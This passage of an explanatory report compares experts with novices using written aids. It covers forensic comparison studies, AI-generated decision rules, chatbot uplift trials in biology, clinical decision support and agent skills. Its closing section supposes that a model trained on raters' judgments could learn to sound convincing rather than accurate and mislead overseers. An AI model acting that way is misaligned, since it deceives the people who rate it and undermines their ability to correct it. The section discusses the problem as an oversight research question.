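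Researchers can get round this problem by measuring what happens to the children. In the ePOCT+ trials, children did about as well with far fewer antibiotics, which suggests that many of the usual prescriptions were unnecessary. But most children with coughs and fevers recover whatever the clinician decides, so the result is weak evidence of whether she would recognise the few in danger. Beynon and colleagues ran a trial large enough to look for an effect on those few, with 157,677 children at 172 clinics in India and Tanzania. Some clinics received devices for measuring blood oxygen, and some of the Tanzanian ones also received decision software. Neither reduced deaths and late or unplanned hospital admissions. Better detection may not have been enough, because a child whom a health worker correctly refers still has to reach a hospital with oxygen.

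## Forensic comparison of fingerprints, faces and handwriting

Fingerprint researchers can know for certain that two prints match, because they can take both from the same finger. Researchers who test health workers usually have to treat an expert's diagnosis as the right answer. Forensic tests therefore give unusually reliable figures for how accurate experts are and how far behind them non-experts start. Fingerprint examiners also follow a well-known written protocol, but it leaves the hardest part of the judgment to them.

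### What ACE-V tells an examiner to do

Suppose a burglar leaves a smudged print on a window. An examiner compares this latent print with an exemplar, a clearer print that the police took from a known person with ink or a scanner. The usual method is ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification:

1. *Analysis.* The examiner studies the latent print on its own and decides whether it is clear enough to compare. If not, she records it as having no value and stops.
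2. *Comparison.* She puts it beside the exemplar and checks whether the details of the ridges agree, such as the places where a ridge ends or splits in two.
3. *Evaluation.* She concludes that the prints come from the same finger (identification), that they come from different fingers (exclusion), or that she can't tell (inconclusive).
4. *Verification.* Another examiner repeats the comparison. The guidelines of an American working group require this for identifications but not for exclusions or inconclusive answers.

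ACE-V sets the order of the examiner's work and has her record a decision at each stage, but it doesn't specify how many details must agree, or how clear they must be, before she may call two prints a match. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports that examiners make this judgment from expertise and that it has no objective basis. The Canadian C-Spine Rule, by contrast, gives a nurse specific criteria for deciding whether to scan a patient's neck.

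Some facial examiners use ACE-V too. *Forensic Facial Comparison* describes a version that adds a standard list of features to compare.

### Tests with known answers

The FBI misidentified a fingerprint after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and a committee it then set up recommended measuring how accurate examiners are. Researchers do this with black-box studies, in which they give examiners pairs of prints whose origin the researchers know, and score the examiners' conclusions without asking how they reached them. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* notes that a 2016 report by US presidential advisers recommended this design for methods that depend on subjective decisions.

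Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. To make the task hard, they took the non-matching pairs from searches of an FBI database of 58 million people, which returns the prints most similar to the latent print. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer test of 156 examiners that used the FBI's current database.

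| Examiner's answer | Same finger, 2011 study | Same finger, 2025 study | Different fingers, 2011 study | Different fingers, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 32% | 62.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 5% | 4.2% | 71% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive or no value | 63% | 33.3% | 29% | 30.1% |

The earlier team deliberately included poor prints to see whether examiners would agree on which ones were usable, so the rise from 32% to 62.6% doesn't mean that examiners became twice as good.

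Wrong identifications (false positives), which can send an innocent person to prison, were very rare in both studies. Ulery and colleagues counted six in 4,083 comparisons. In the newer study, one examiner made most of the wrong identifications, so the rate would have been much lower without that examiner.

Wrong exclusions (false negatives) were far more common. In the 2011 study, 85% of examiners made at least one, although 65% said they were unaware of having ever made one since their training. The size of this error rate depends on what one divides by. Examiners wrongly excluded about 5% of all the same-finger pairs they saw and 7.5% of those they judged clear enough to identify. They also gave no conclusion on most of the pairs, so of the same-finger pairs on which they did commit themselves, they were wrong about 14% of the time:

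5.3 / (32 + 5.3) ≈ 0.14

The same calculation gives about 6% for the newer study.

These examiners worked alone, without verification, which seems to be the part of ACE-V with the clearest benefit. No two examiners made the same wrong identification in either study, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught all of these errors. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude only 0.85% of same-finger pairs. However, the second examiner must not know the first one's answer, and few laboratories work that way. A second opinion also helps less when the print is misleading. In one same-finger pair with a badly distorted exemplar, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the match.

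The examiners also knew they were taking a test, and most had volunteered. A jury would learn little about one difficult print from an average over easy and difficult pairs.

### One protocol, many thresholds

ACE-V does not seem to settle what counts as enough agreement, because examiners who follow it often give different answers. In the 2011 study, individual examiners reached a conclusion on anywhere from 15% to 64% of the same-finger pairs they saw. Part of that spread is chance, because each examiner saw a different selection of pairs. But one examiner also often identified a print that another called inconclusive. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute the differences to each examiner applying their own unstated thresholds.

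A high threshold can make an examiner look very accurate. One participant in the 2011 study made no wrong exclusions, but identified only 16% of the same-finger pairs and correctly excluded only 5% of the different-finger pairs that he or she judged clear enough to identify. An examiner who reaches so few correct conclusions is almost useless to the police.

Examiners can also change their own decisions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery's team retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

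### Examiners against students

Black-box studies usually test only professionals, so they can't show how much of their accuracy comes from expertise. Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, gave the same fingerprint pairs to 37 Australian police examiners and 37 undergraduates. The 12-point response scale had no inconclusive option, so everyone had to lean towards a match or a non-match.

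The examiners correctly identified 92% of the matching pairs. They wrongly matched only three of the 444 pairs that looked alike but came from different people (0.7%), whereas the students wrongly matched 55%, more than they would have by guessing at random. Like people who leaf through a field guide, the students were too ready to accept a close resemblance as a match.

The students had no written aid, so this experiment measures the gap but does not test what might close it. A few weeks of teaching is apparently not enough. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) describes a later experiment that included trainees. New trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matches from similar non-matches, only more reluctant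 to say that prints matched. Trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience were about as accurate as qualified experts with 17.5 years.

### Teaching people which fingerprint features are rare

In ACE-V, the examiner compares details without ranking them, but rare details are better evidence than common ones. Two photographs of men are more likely to show the same person if both men have a large scar than if both have brown hair. Similarly, many fingerprints contain ridges that split in two, but few contain a "lake", where a ridge splits and quickly rejoins.

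In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a lesson of about five and a half minutes. It explained why rare features matter, showed examples of rare and common ones, and told people to rely on the rare ones. Participants judged whether pairs of prints matched before and after the lesson. The researchers scored them using d′ (d-prime), which is 0 for someone who can't tell matches from non-matches and rises with the ability to tell them apart. The percentages below are rough conversions from d′ that assume participants had no bias towards either answer.

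| Who had the fingerprint lesson | d′ before | d′ after | Rough accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, second experiment | 0.80 | 1.00 | 66% to 69% |
| Novices, third experiment | 0.69 | 0.60 | 63% to 62% |
| Examiners, third experiment | 3.03 | 3.30 | 94% to 95% |

In the second experiment, the novices gained about three points, while a control group that had a lesson on resolving conflicts did not improve. The examiners took a similar test, so one can estimate the share of the gap that the lesson closed:

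(69 − 66) / (94 − 66) ≈ 0.11

Growns and colleagues describe the novices' improvement as 9%, but it came only from pairs that didn't match, so the gain over all pairs was smaller. The third experiment had only 52 novices, and they did not improve. An analysis that pooled the experiments favoured a real benefit for novices, but it compared only their scores before and after the lesson, without a control group.

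The examiners had worked for 13 years on average, but a lesson of a few minutes still helped them get about four more matching pairs right in every hundred. One possible reason is that their own training had never covered how the rarity of a feature affects its value as evidence.

Participants may have had few chances to use the lesson. The researchers did not choose prints for their rare features or count how many had them, and users cannot apply the advice to a print without a visible lake or dot. They also have to recognise a lake in a smudge, which they may not learn to do from a few clean examples.

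### Face-comparison courses that don't work

Passport officers and police staff often have to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. Most people find this hard, so agencies commonly send staff on training courses. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 such courses from several countries. All 11 taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, but only two mentioned error rates.

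The researchers tested four of the courses. Two one-hour online courses did not improve students' accuracy. A half-day course did not improve the accuracy of 204 government staff who had done the job for an average of seven years, although 93% of them believed they had improved.

The last course took three days and introduced 32 British police officers and civilian staff to the methods of forensic facial examiners. They made a small but significant gain, to 93%, on a standard test with good photographs. They did not improve on images typical of their casework, such as a mugshot beside a frame from a security camera. On those images they scored 72% after the course, and students who had taken other training scored 71%.

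Facial examiners are more accurate than novices, so their skill must come from something other than short courses. Towler and colleagues suggest that it comes from mentoring by senior colleagues and feedback on real cases, but people who become examiners may also have been good at comparing faces before they started.

### Ears and facial marks

The courses may have failed because they told people to compare features without telling them which ones to trust. Towler and two colleagues had already tested which features were most useful in an experiment published in 2017. They had examiners and novices rate how similar 11 features looked in pairs of faces, then calculated how well the ratings of each feature predicted whether both photographs showed the same person. The examiners' ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as scars and freckles, were the best predictors. Novices said they relied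 mainly on the eyes and the shape of the face.

Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, put the result into a set of slides that took about six minutes to read. One group learned to rely on ears and facial marks. Another had similar slides with the ranking reversed, so that the mouth and the shape of the face seemed most useful. A control group read about resolving conflicts. The results for 121 people recruited online, on good photographs, were:

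| Slides | Before | After | Believed they had improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Mouth and face shape | 81% | 74% | 86% |
| Control | 79% | 76% | 31% |

The slides on ears and marks raised accuracy by five points, while the slides with the reversed ranking lowered it by seven. Both versions advised breaking the face into parts, so the benefit evidently came from the choice of features. Most readers of each version thought it had helped them, so a plausible guide to the wrong cues can lower accuracy without its users noticing.

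Towler and colleagues say that the slides account for roughly half of the examiners' advantage. In the 2017 experiment, examiners were right 89% of the time and novices 78%, so the five-point gain is a little under half of the 11-point gap. But the gain comes from a different and probably easier test, on which novices started at 81%, so the fraction is only a rough guide.

The benefit also shrank when one photograph was of low quality, and the overall gain on such pairs was not significant. A blurred image may not show freckles or the shape of an earlobe. Ears often stay visible, however, when a mask covers the mouth. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) found in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* that less than two minutes of the same advice raised accuracy on masked faces by about 5%.

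### Experts without training

Psychologists call people who are exceptionally good with faces without training super-recognisers. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared them with several other groups on difficult pairs of photographs. The score was the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1.

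| Group | Number | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker decisions | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The differences among the top three groups were not statistically significant. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored higher than examiners on one test (97% to 90%), though this difference could also be due to chance. If untrained people can do about as well as examiners, part of the examiners' advantage may be a talent they had before they were hired, which no written aid could pass on.

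The true gap between students and the other groups is probably smaller than the measured one, because the students did the test in one sitting, whereas everyone else had three months and could use their usual tools. Individual scores also overlapped a great deal between groups, and each of the top three groups included someone who did worse than the typical student.

Phillips and colleagues tested four face recognition algorithms on the same pairs. The oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, the same as the students, and the best of two from 2017 scored 0.96, slightly above the typical examiner. Today's algorithms are probably more accurate. Averaging the ratings of ten students raised their score to 0.88, and averaging those of three super-recognisers typically produced no errors. An agency that can't hire examiners might therefore gain more by selecting talented staff and pooling their answers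 than by writing them a guide.

### Fast perception and features that can be taught

In experiments by Thompson and colleagues, fingerprint examiners could tell matching prints from non-matching ones when they saw them for two seconds or less, which is too short for anyone to go through the ridge details one at a time. The researchers therefore doubt examiners' claim that their accuracy comes from careful, step-by-step analysis. Experts also outperformed novices when the researchers covered the prints in visual noise or showed the two prints a few seconds apart.

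Thompson and colleagues conclude that examiners draw on memories of the huge number of prints they have seen. Examiners learn from experience how much two impressions of one finger can differ and how similar two different fingers can look. If this conclusion is right, ACE-V describes the order in which examiners work but doesn't explain their accuracy. The Dreyfuses made a similar point about experts and rules.

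The evidence is mixed. People recognise upright faces much better than inverted ones, and psychologists often take this as a sign that people perceive a face as a whole. Thompson and colleagues expected the same effect in examiners looking at fingerprints but did not find it. Growns and colleagues point out that examiners' lead over novices grows when both have more time, which suggests that slow comparison of features adds something to the quick impression.

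Facial examiners seem to rely even more on separate features. They work slowly, and turning the photographs upside down reduces their accuracy less than it reduces novices' accuracy. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole range of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers. The two groups can apparently reach similar accuracy in different ways, and the examiners' way looks easier to teach.

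Writing a guide also doesn't require knowing how experts see. Growns and colleagues took their rare features from counts of real fingerprints, without asking examiners what they look at. Towler and colleagues needed examiners' ratings, but used them to find informative features, much as Biederman and Shiffrar used the areas an expert had circled to find the cue for sexing chicks.

So far, though, the features that researchers have taught account for perhaps half of the examiners' advantage with faces and about a tenth with fingerprints. Researchers may still find more informative fingerprint features, but the current results fit Thompson's view that most of an examiner's skill comes from having seen a great many prints.

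### Handwriting and the option not to answer

Handwriting examiners compare documents to decide whether the same person wrote them. In *Writer identification by professional document examiners* (1997), more than 100 professionals and a control group of lay people with a similar level of education each compared 144 pairs of documents. The professionals wrongly matched 6.5% of the documents, and the lay people wrongly matched 38.3%. Neither this study nor the review below tested whether a written guide would help lay people.

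Crot and Marquis (2024), in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*, combined the results of many such studies. Examiners made errors in 2.63% of their answers on average and lay people in 20.16%. But examiners also answered "inconclusive" far more often, 21.96% of the time compared with 8.13%. The gap between the groups depends heavily on how one treats those answers. If all these figures are shares of all answers, the possibilities are:

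| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Examiners' errors | Lay people's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| Left out of the total | 3.4% | 21.9% |
| Replaced by a coin toss | 13.6% | 24.2% |
| Errors | 24.6% | 28.3% |

In the top row, lay people make nearly eight times as many errors as examiners, while in the bottom row the groups are almost equal. None of these treatments is obviously right. An inconclusive answer is correct if the writing is too poor to judge, but it is a failure if the writing contains enough information to decide. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* argues that false positive and false negative rates alone can't measure performance when people have more than two possible answers. It also describes a proposal by Dror and Langenburg to disallow "inconclusive" when the evidence is sufficient, so that examiners can't use it to avoid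 difficult decisions. But someone would then have to define "sufficient", which ACE-V leaves to the examiner.

Examiners declined to answer more often than lay people, but this caution can't explain the whole difference in their error rates. To match the examiners, lay people would have had to decline on about another 14% of the documents. Even if they had dropped only cases they would have got wrong, about 6% of their remaining answers would still have been errors, more than twice the examiners' rate. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over studies that differed widely.

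Caution seems to be part of what experts learn. Scientific American reports a study in which handwriting examiners with at least two years' training were more accurate than those with less training and gave more "probable" conclusions. Overall, examiners wrongly attributed two samples to one writer in 3.1% of cases, and in 8.7% when the writers were twins.

A written aid that told lay people only to answer "inconclusive" whenever they felt unsure could close up to about four fifths of the gap in the top row of the table, but none of the gap in the bottom row. It would not teach them anything about handwriting. Tangen and colleagues avoided this problem by making everyone choose, and Phillips and colleagues by collecting confidence ratings. Both methods measure how well people can tell a match from a non-match, but not whether a non-expert would know when to leave a case to someone else.

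## People working from guidance written by AI models

McKibben and Frey spent more than 195 hours writing and testing a key for telling apart two species of chipmunk. An AI model can write something that looks like such a key in seconds, on almost any subject. If the text is good, it could help people with thousands of tasks for which no expert has had time to write a guide. But few experiments on AI-written guidance have compared the people using it with experts.

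AI models can give guidance as a few fixed sentences that every reader gets, or through a live conversation. Someone can test the fixed sentences before anyone relies on them. In a conversation, the user has to ask a good question and then judge a reply that nobody has checked.

In a conversation, the model also receives the case itself. Someone who types in the question and copies the reply may score well without learning anything. Their score then mostly measures the model's accuracy, and they will copy its errors too. Researchers can test what people have understood by giving them new cases without the model, but few have done so.

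### Instructions for choosing a mortgage

Goldberg built his formulas from experts' judgments. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, built a system that needs no expert to imitate. It isn't a chatbot, and it produces its instructions in four steps:

1. The researchers describe a decision as a game in which the player looks up hidden pieces of information before choosing.
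2. A program searches by trial and error for a good strategy: what to look up, in what order, and when to stop.
3. A second program finds a short logical formula that approximates the strategy.
4. A third program turns the formula into ordered steps and fills in words such as "hotels" and "prices" from a dictionary that the researchers supply.

The researchers chose the dictionary's wording after testing in pilot studies which phrases people followed best, so the instructions were partly the researchers' own work.

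In one test, 109 people recruited online had to pick the cheapest of three mortgages. Each mortgage had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the 25 years after that. All nine rates were hidden, and participants could uncover only three. About half of the participants saw two sentences of generated advice, which told them to uncover the longest-term rates first. They picked the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people without the advice. No experts took part, but measured against a perfect score, the advice closed 64% of the gap:

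(80.7 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) ≈ 0.64

The mortgage task suited the advice very well, because Becker and colleagues had designed it so that the long-term rates mattered most, and the cheapest mortgage was always the one whose rates fell over time. In a second task, planning a road trip with cheap hotels, the same kind of advice raised the average score from 237 to 276 points. Participants' searches in that task matched the advice only about half the time, so they missed some of the possible benefit.

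The form of the instructions also matters. In an earlier experiment, 42 people had to carry out a search strategy exactly. Half had a flowchart for checking whether a step they were considering was allowed, and half had a short list of what to do next. People with the list made 85% of their clicks correctly and took 21 seconds per trial, compared with 69% and 32 seconds for people with the flowchart. (The researchers wrote that list by hand, before they had a program that could do it.)

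Becker and colleagues could not tell why the advice worked. Participants may have understood that a rate lasting 25 years matters more than one lasting a single year, or they may have just followed the advice, and either would produce the same score in this study. But a borrower who plans to sell the house in two years should look at the short-term rates, and someone who only follows the advice would look at the long-term ones. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by changing the situation or taking the advice away, but they did neither.

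### Rules for spotting fake reviews and AI-written stories

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write rules for tasks that are much harder to describe as a game. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write rules for telling fake hotel reviews from real ones and AI-written stories from human ones.

They had a model write the rules from its general knowledge, from summaries of published research, or from labelled examples. In the last method, the model proposed rules after seeing a few examples, applied them to more, kept the rules that did well, and wrote new ones to cover its mistakes. The table shows how accurately GPT-4o-mini judged new cases with each set of rules. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

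| Source of the rules | Hotel reviews | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 55% | 56% |
| The model's general knowledge | 69% | 53% |
| Published research | 59% | 54% |
| Labelled examples | 75% | 69% |
| Best mix of research and examples | 78% | 69% |

For the stories, the rules the model wrote without labelled examples were no better than no rules. Checking rules against real cases made them useful. The unchecked rules probably sounded reasonable too, as clinicians' beliefs about intricate patterns in MMPI scores did.

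Liu and colleagues then gave people the three rules whose removal had most reduced the model's accuracy. One rule was that human writing tends to be conversational, while AI writing is more formal and lacks idioms. The researchers recruited 60 people online, gave the rules to some of them at random, and had each person judge 14 items. With the rules, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 64.6% on the reviews and from 58.9% to 73.1% on the stories. Both gains were statistically significant, though the evidence for the smaller one was fairly weak (p = 0.04).

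Participants could not copy the model's answers, because everyone had the same fixed rules and the model gave no advice on individual reviews or stories. They still had to decide whether a story sounded conversational. The gains therefore come from people reading cues and applying rules themselves, as they would with a human-written instruction to judge a statement by its detail.

Participants said they used at least one rule on more than 90% of the stories, and all of them found the rules helpful. Their approval is weak evidence that the rules worked, since most people who read Towler's slides about the wrong facial features also believed they had improved. The experiment included no experts and no rules written by people, so it can't show whether human-written rules would have worked better. The rules for stories may also go out of date quickly, because they describe how a 2024 model wrote.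 They might not fit stories by a newer model, or by the same model when instructed to write casually.

### Chess ideas taught by example

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. No human expert could write a guide to everything it has learned, because some of it may be new to everyone. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of this knowledge to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

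The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that distinguished the moves it preferred from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of the program, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped patterns that human games could explain about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can chase it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the square that the grandmaster would have chosen initially. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so the seemingly wasted move allows White to sacrifice the queen later and still come out ahead.

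Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles based on three or four such patterns, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. The biggest individual improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

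The last puzzles were new and the grandmasters had no help with them, so they could not have copied the answers. But the study had no comparison group, and the players may have learned only that the puzzles called for strange-looking moves. They improved on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed level on three and got worse on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on old habits.

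Schut and colleagues used no words in this teaching, partly because methods for generating written explanations can fail. They also argue that describing a new idea will always make it sound like an old one, since the words already have meanings. They warn that their own descriptions of the patterns may be incomplete. Examples may therefore be a better way to pass on what a model has learned, at least to people who already know a great deal. A beginner given the same puzzles would probably not know what to look for.

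### Answering questions with a chatbot

People who consult a chatbot can ask about the exact case in front of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps novices with difficult biology problems on paper or on a computer. Some participants could use only the internet, while others also had models from 2025 such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

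Experts had answered four of the same sets of questions without AI, and novices with models beat them on three. On one set, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. By that measure, the models closed 132% of the gap:

(27.7 − 5.1) / (22.2 − 5.1) ≈ 1.32

The comparison favors the novices because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people without a science background supplied the novices' answers to the multiple-choice and short written questions. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models.

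Novices failed to use much of the information the models could provide. On another set, the best model working alone scored 49% and experts scored 33%, but novices with access to models scored only 25%. Novices would have outscored the experts by copying the best model's answers. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to do better. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They apparently rejected some correct answers or accepted the wrong model's.

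On one exam, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The novices may have contributed something themselves, but the result is hard to interpret because a few participants had found questions from that exam online.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When completely sure of an answer, novices with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models. The models somewhat improved people's judgment of their own answers, but not enough to make their confident answers reliable.

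### From written answers to laboratory work

Copying is much less useful when the task requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone on biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

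Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. However, people with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

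So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, it suggests that those models are unlikely to improve laboratory work as much as they improved answers to written questions. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment conveys details that written instructions leave out. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

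The contrast between the two studies fits Collins's view that some skills are hard to pass on in writing, but the studies differed in more than manual skill. A laboratory project takes weeks and depends on many decisions, any of which can ruin it, while a written question needs one answer. The models were also sometimes wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice or to ask a better question. A trial that gave some novices an expert's written instructions and others a model's would help separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of following good advice.

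### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Chatbot users get little help if they don't know what to ask. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried to solve this by having a model comment without being asked. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of written help that Penda gave these officers.

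In 2019 and 2020, Penda added fixed decision trees to its electronic records. The trees and other efforts to improve care raised adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered only some common conditions. In February 2024, Penda introduced a language model that clinicians could consult by clicking a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

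The third version, which began in January 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read the patient's record whenever the clinician finished a section, such as the diagnosis, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concerns. Clinicians could choose whether to open a yellow comment. A red comment popped up, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing, although the decision remained theirs. Setting the threshold for red took several attempts because clinicians ignored the alerts if there were too many.

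Penda gave this version to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians looked for errors in the records:

| Type of error | Reduction with the model | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that clinicians made a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without the model and 29% with it. If expert accuracy means making no errors by the physicians' ratings, the model closed 16% of the gap for diagnosis and 13% for treatment, the same as the reductions in errors. The true shares are probably larger, since physicians working in the same busy clinics would make errors too, but the study had no such physicians to compare with.

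The physicians judged only the clinicians' notes. Reminders from the model may have led clinicians to record more symptoms without asking more questions, which could explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the model's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the trials of ePOCT+, most patients would have recovered anyway, so their recovery is a weak test of the advice. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which gave them an interest in a good result.

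Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. The model may have detected errors that physicians missed, or its ratings may have been biased towards the kind of care that a related model had recommended.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians learned from the advice. The model's first comment was red in 45% of visits at the start and 35% by the end, so clinicians had evidently begun to avoid some problems before the model pointed them out. They may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned what triggered a red alert. Missing vital signs triggered one, for instance, and a clinician can learn to enter them without changing how she reaches a diagnosis. Testing the clinicians after switching the model off would have helped to show which it was.

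### Procedures written for AI agents

None of these experiments compared a guide written by a model with one written by a person. Researchers have made that comparison using AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) instead of human readers. An agent can work from a "skill", a folder of written instructions that may also contain small programs. Researchers can test far more guides with agents than with people, because agents cost little to run and their results can be scored automatically.

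In *SkillsBench* (2026), a model wrote skills for a task, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills but not the writer's reasoning. In all three combinations of model and software tested this way, the model-written skills lowered agents' success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no skills, while human-curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports smaller average effects for the same benchmark, with a loss of 1.3 points from model-written skills and a gain of 16.2 from curated ones.

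*FinSkillBench* (2026) found much the same for investment tasks. Agents opened the skills they had written in nearly every attempt, but these skills rarely made them more accurate. The curated skills had the advantage of including tested programs and precise directions for finding data. These benchmarks therefore compare a complete, tested set of tools and instructions with untested text, and don't show that people write better sentences than models do.

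A human novice might also get more from a model's text than another agent does, because the text may be new to the person but mostly repeats what a copy of the model already knows. But that can't explain why agents in *SkillsBench* did worse with the text than without it. Some of the instructions must have been wrong or distracting, and a novice would be even less likely to notice. Letting models test their instructions on labelled cases might help, since Liu and colleagues found that models wrote much better rules for spotting AI-written stories once they could do so.

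Human authors also misjudge what their readers need. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reused human-written skills from *SkillsBench*, but revised them after finding that some explained things agents could already do and missed the steps where agents got stuck. *SoK* reports that skills lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest loss, 39.3 points, was on a kind of task that agents already did well, where the instructions conflicted with what they would have done on their own.

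## The proposal that AI models write guides for their overseers

Overseers who rate a model's answers can train it well only if they can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of asking a model for a long report on public policy. A rater who doesn't understand the science behind the report can't tell whether it is correct, so she will give high ratings to whatever convinces her. Training on those ratings may make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

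If developers train the model only on questions that people can answer, it may not stay truthful on harder ones. On the easier questions, the true answer is usually also the one a person would expect, so training does little to favour true answers over expected ones. A model that learned to give the expected answer would do well in training and then mislead people about things they didn't understand.

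In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way around this problem called "learning the prior". Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The idea is to put what a model could learn from a large amount of data into a readable guide, which people then use to judge cases they couldn't judge before. Barnes calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm because many questions about it remain open.

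### How it would work

The procedure starts with some cases whose answers people know and some new cases whose answers they don't. It has four steps:

1. A program searches through possible guides. Barnes uses the letter *z* for a guide. People judge how plausible each guide is, and how likely each known answer would be if the guide were true.
2. The program keeps the guide that does best on these two judgments combined.
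3. People use that guide to label a sample of the new cases.
4. Developers train a model to imitate those labels, then run it on the rest of the new cases.

People can't read thousands of candidate guides, so developers would train models to imitate both judgments in the first step, and retrain them as the search moved to different guides. Barnes would also have people compare two guides, or two answers, instead of stating a probability.

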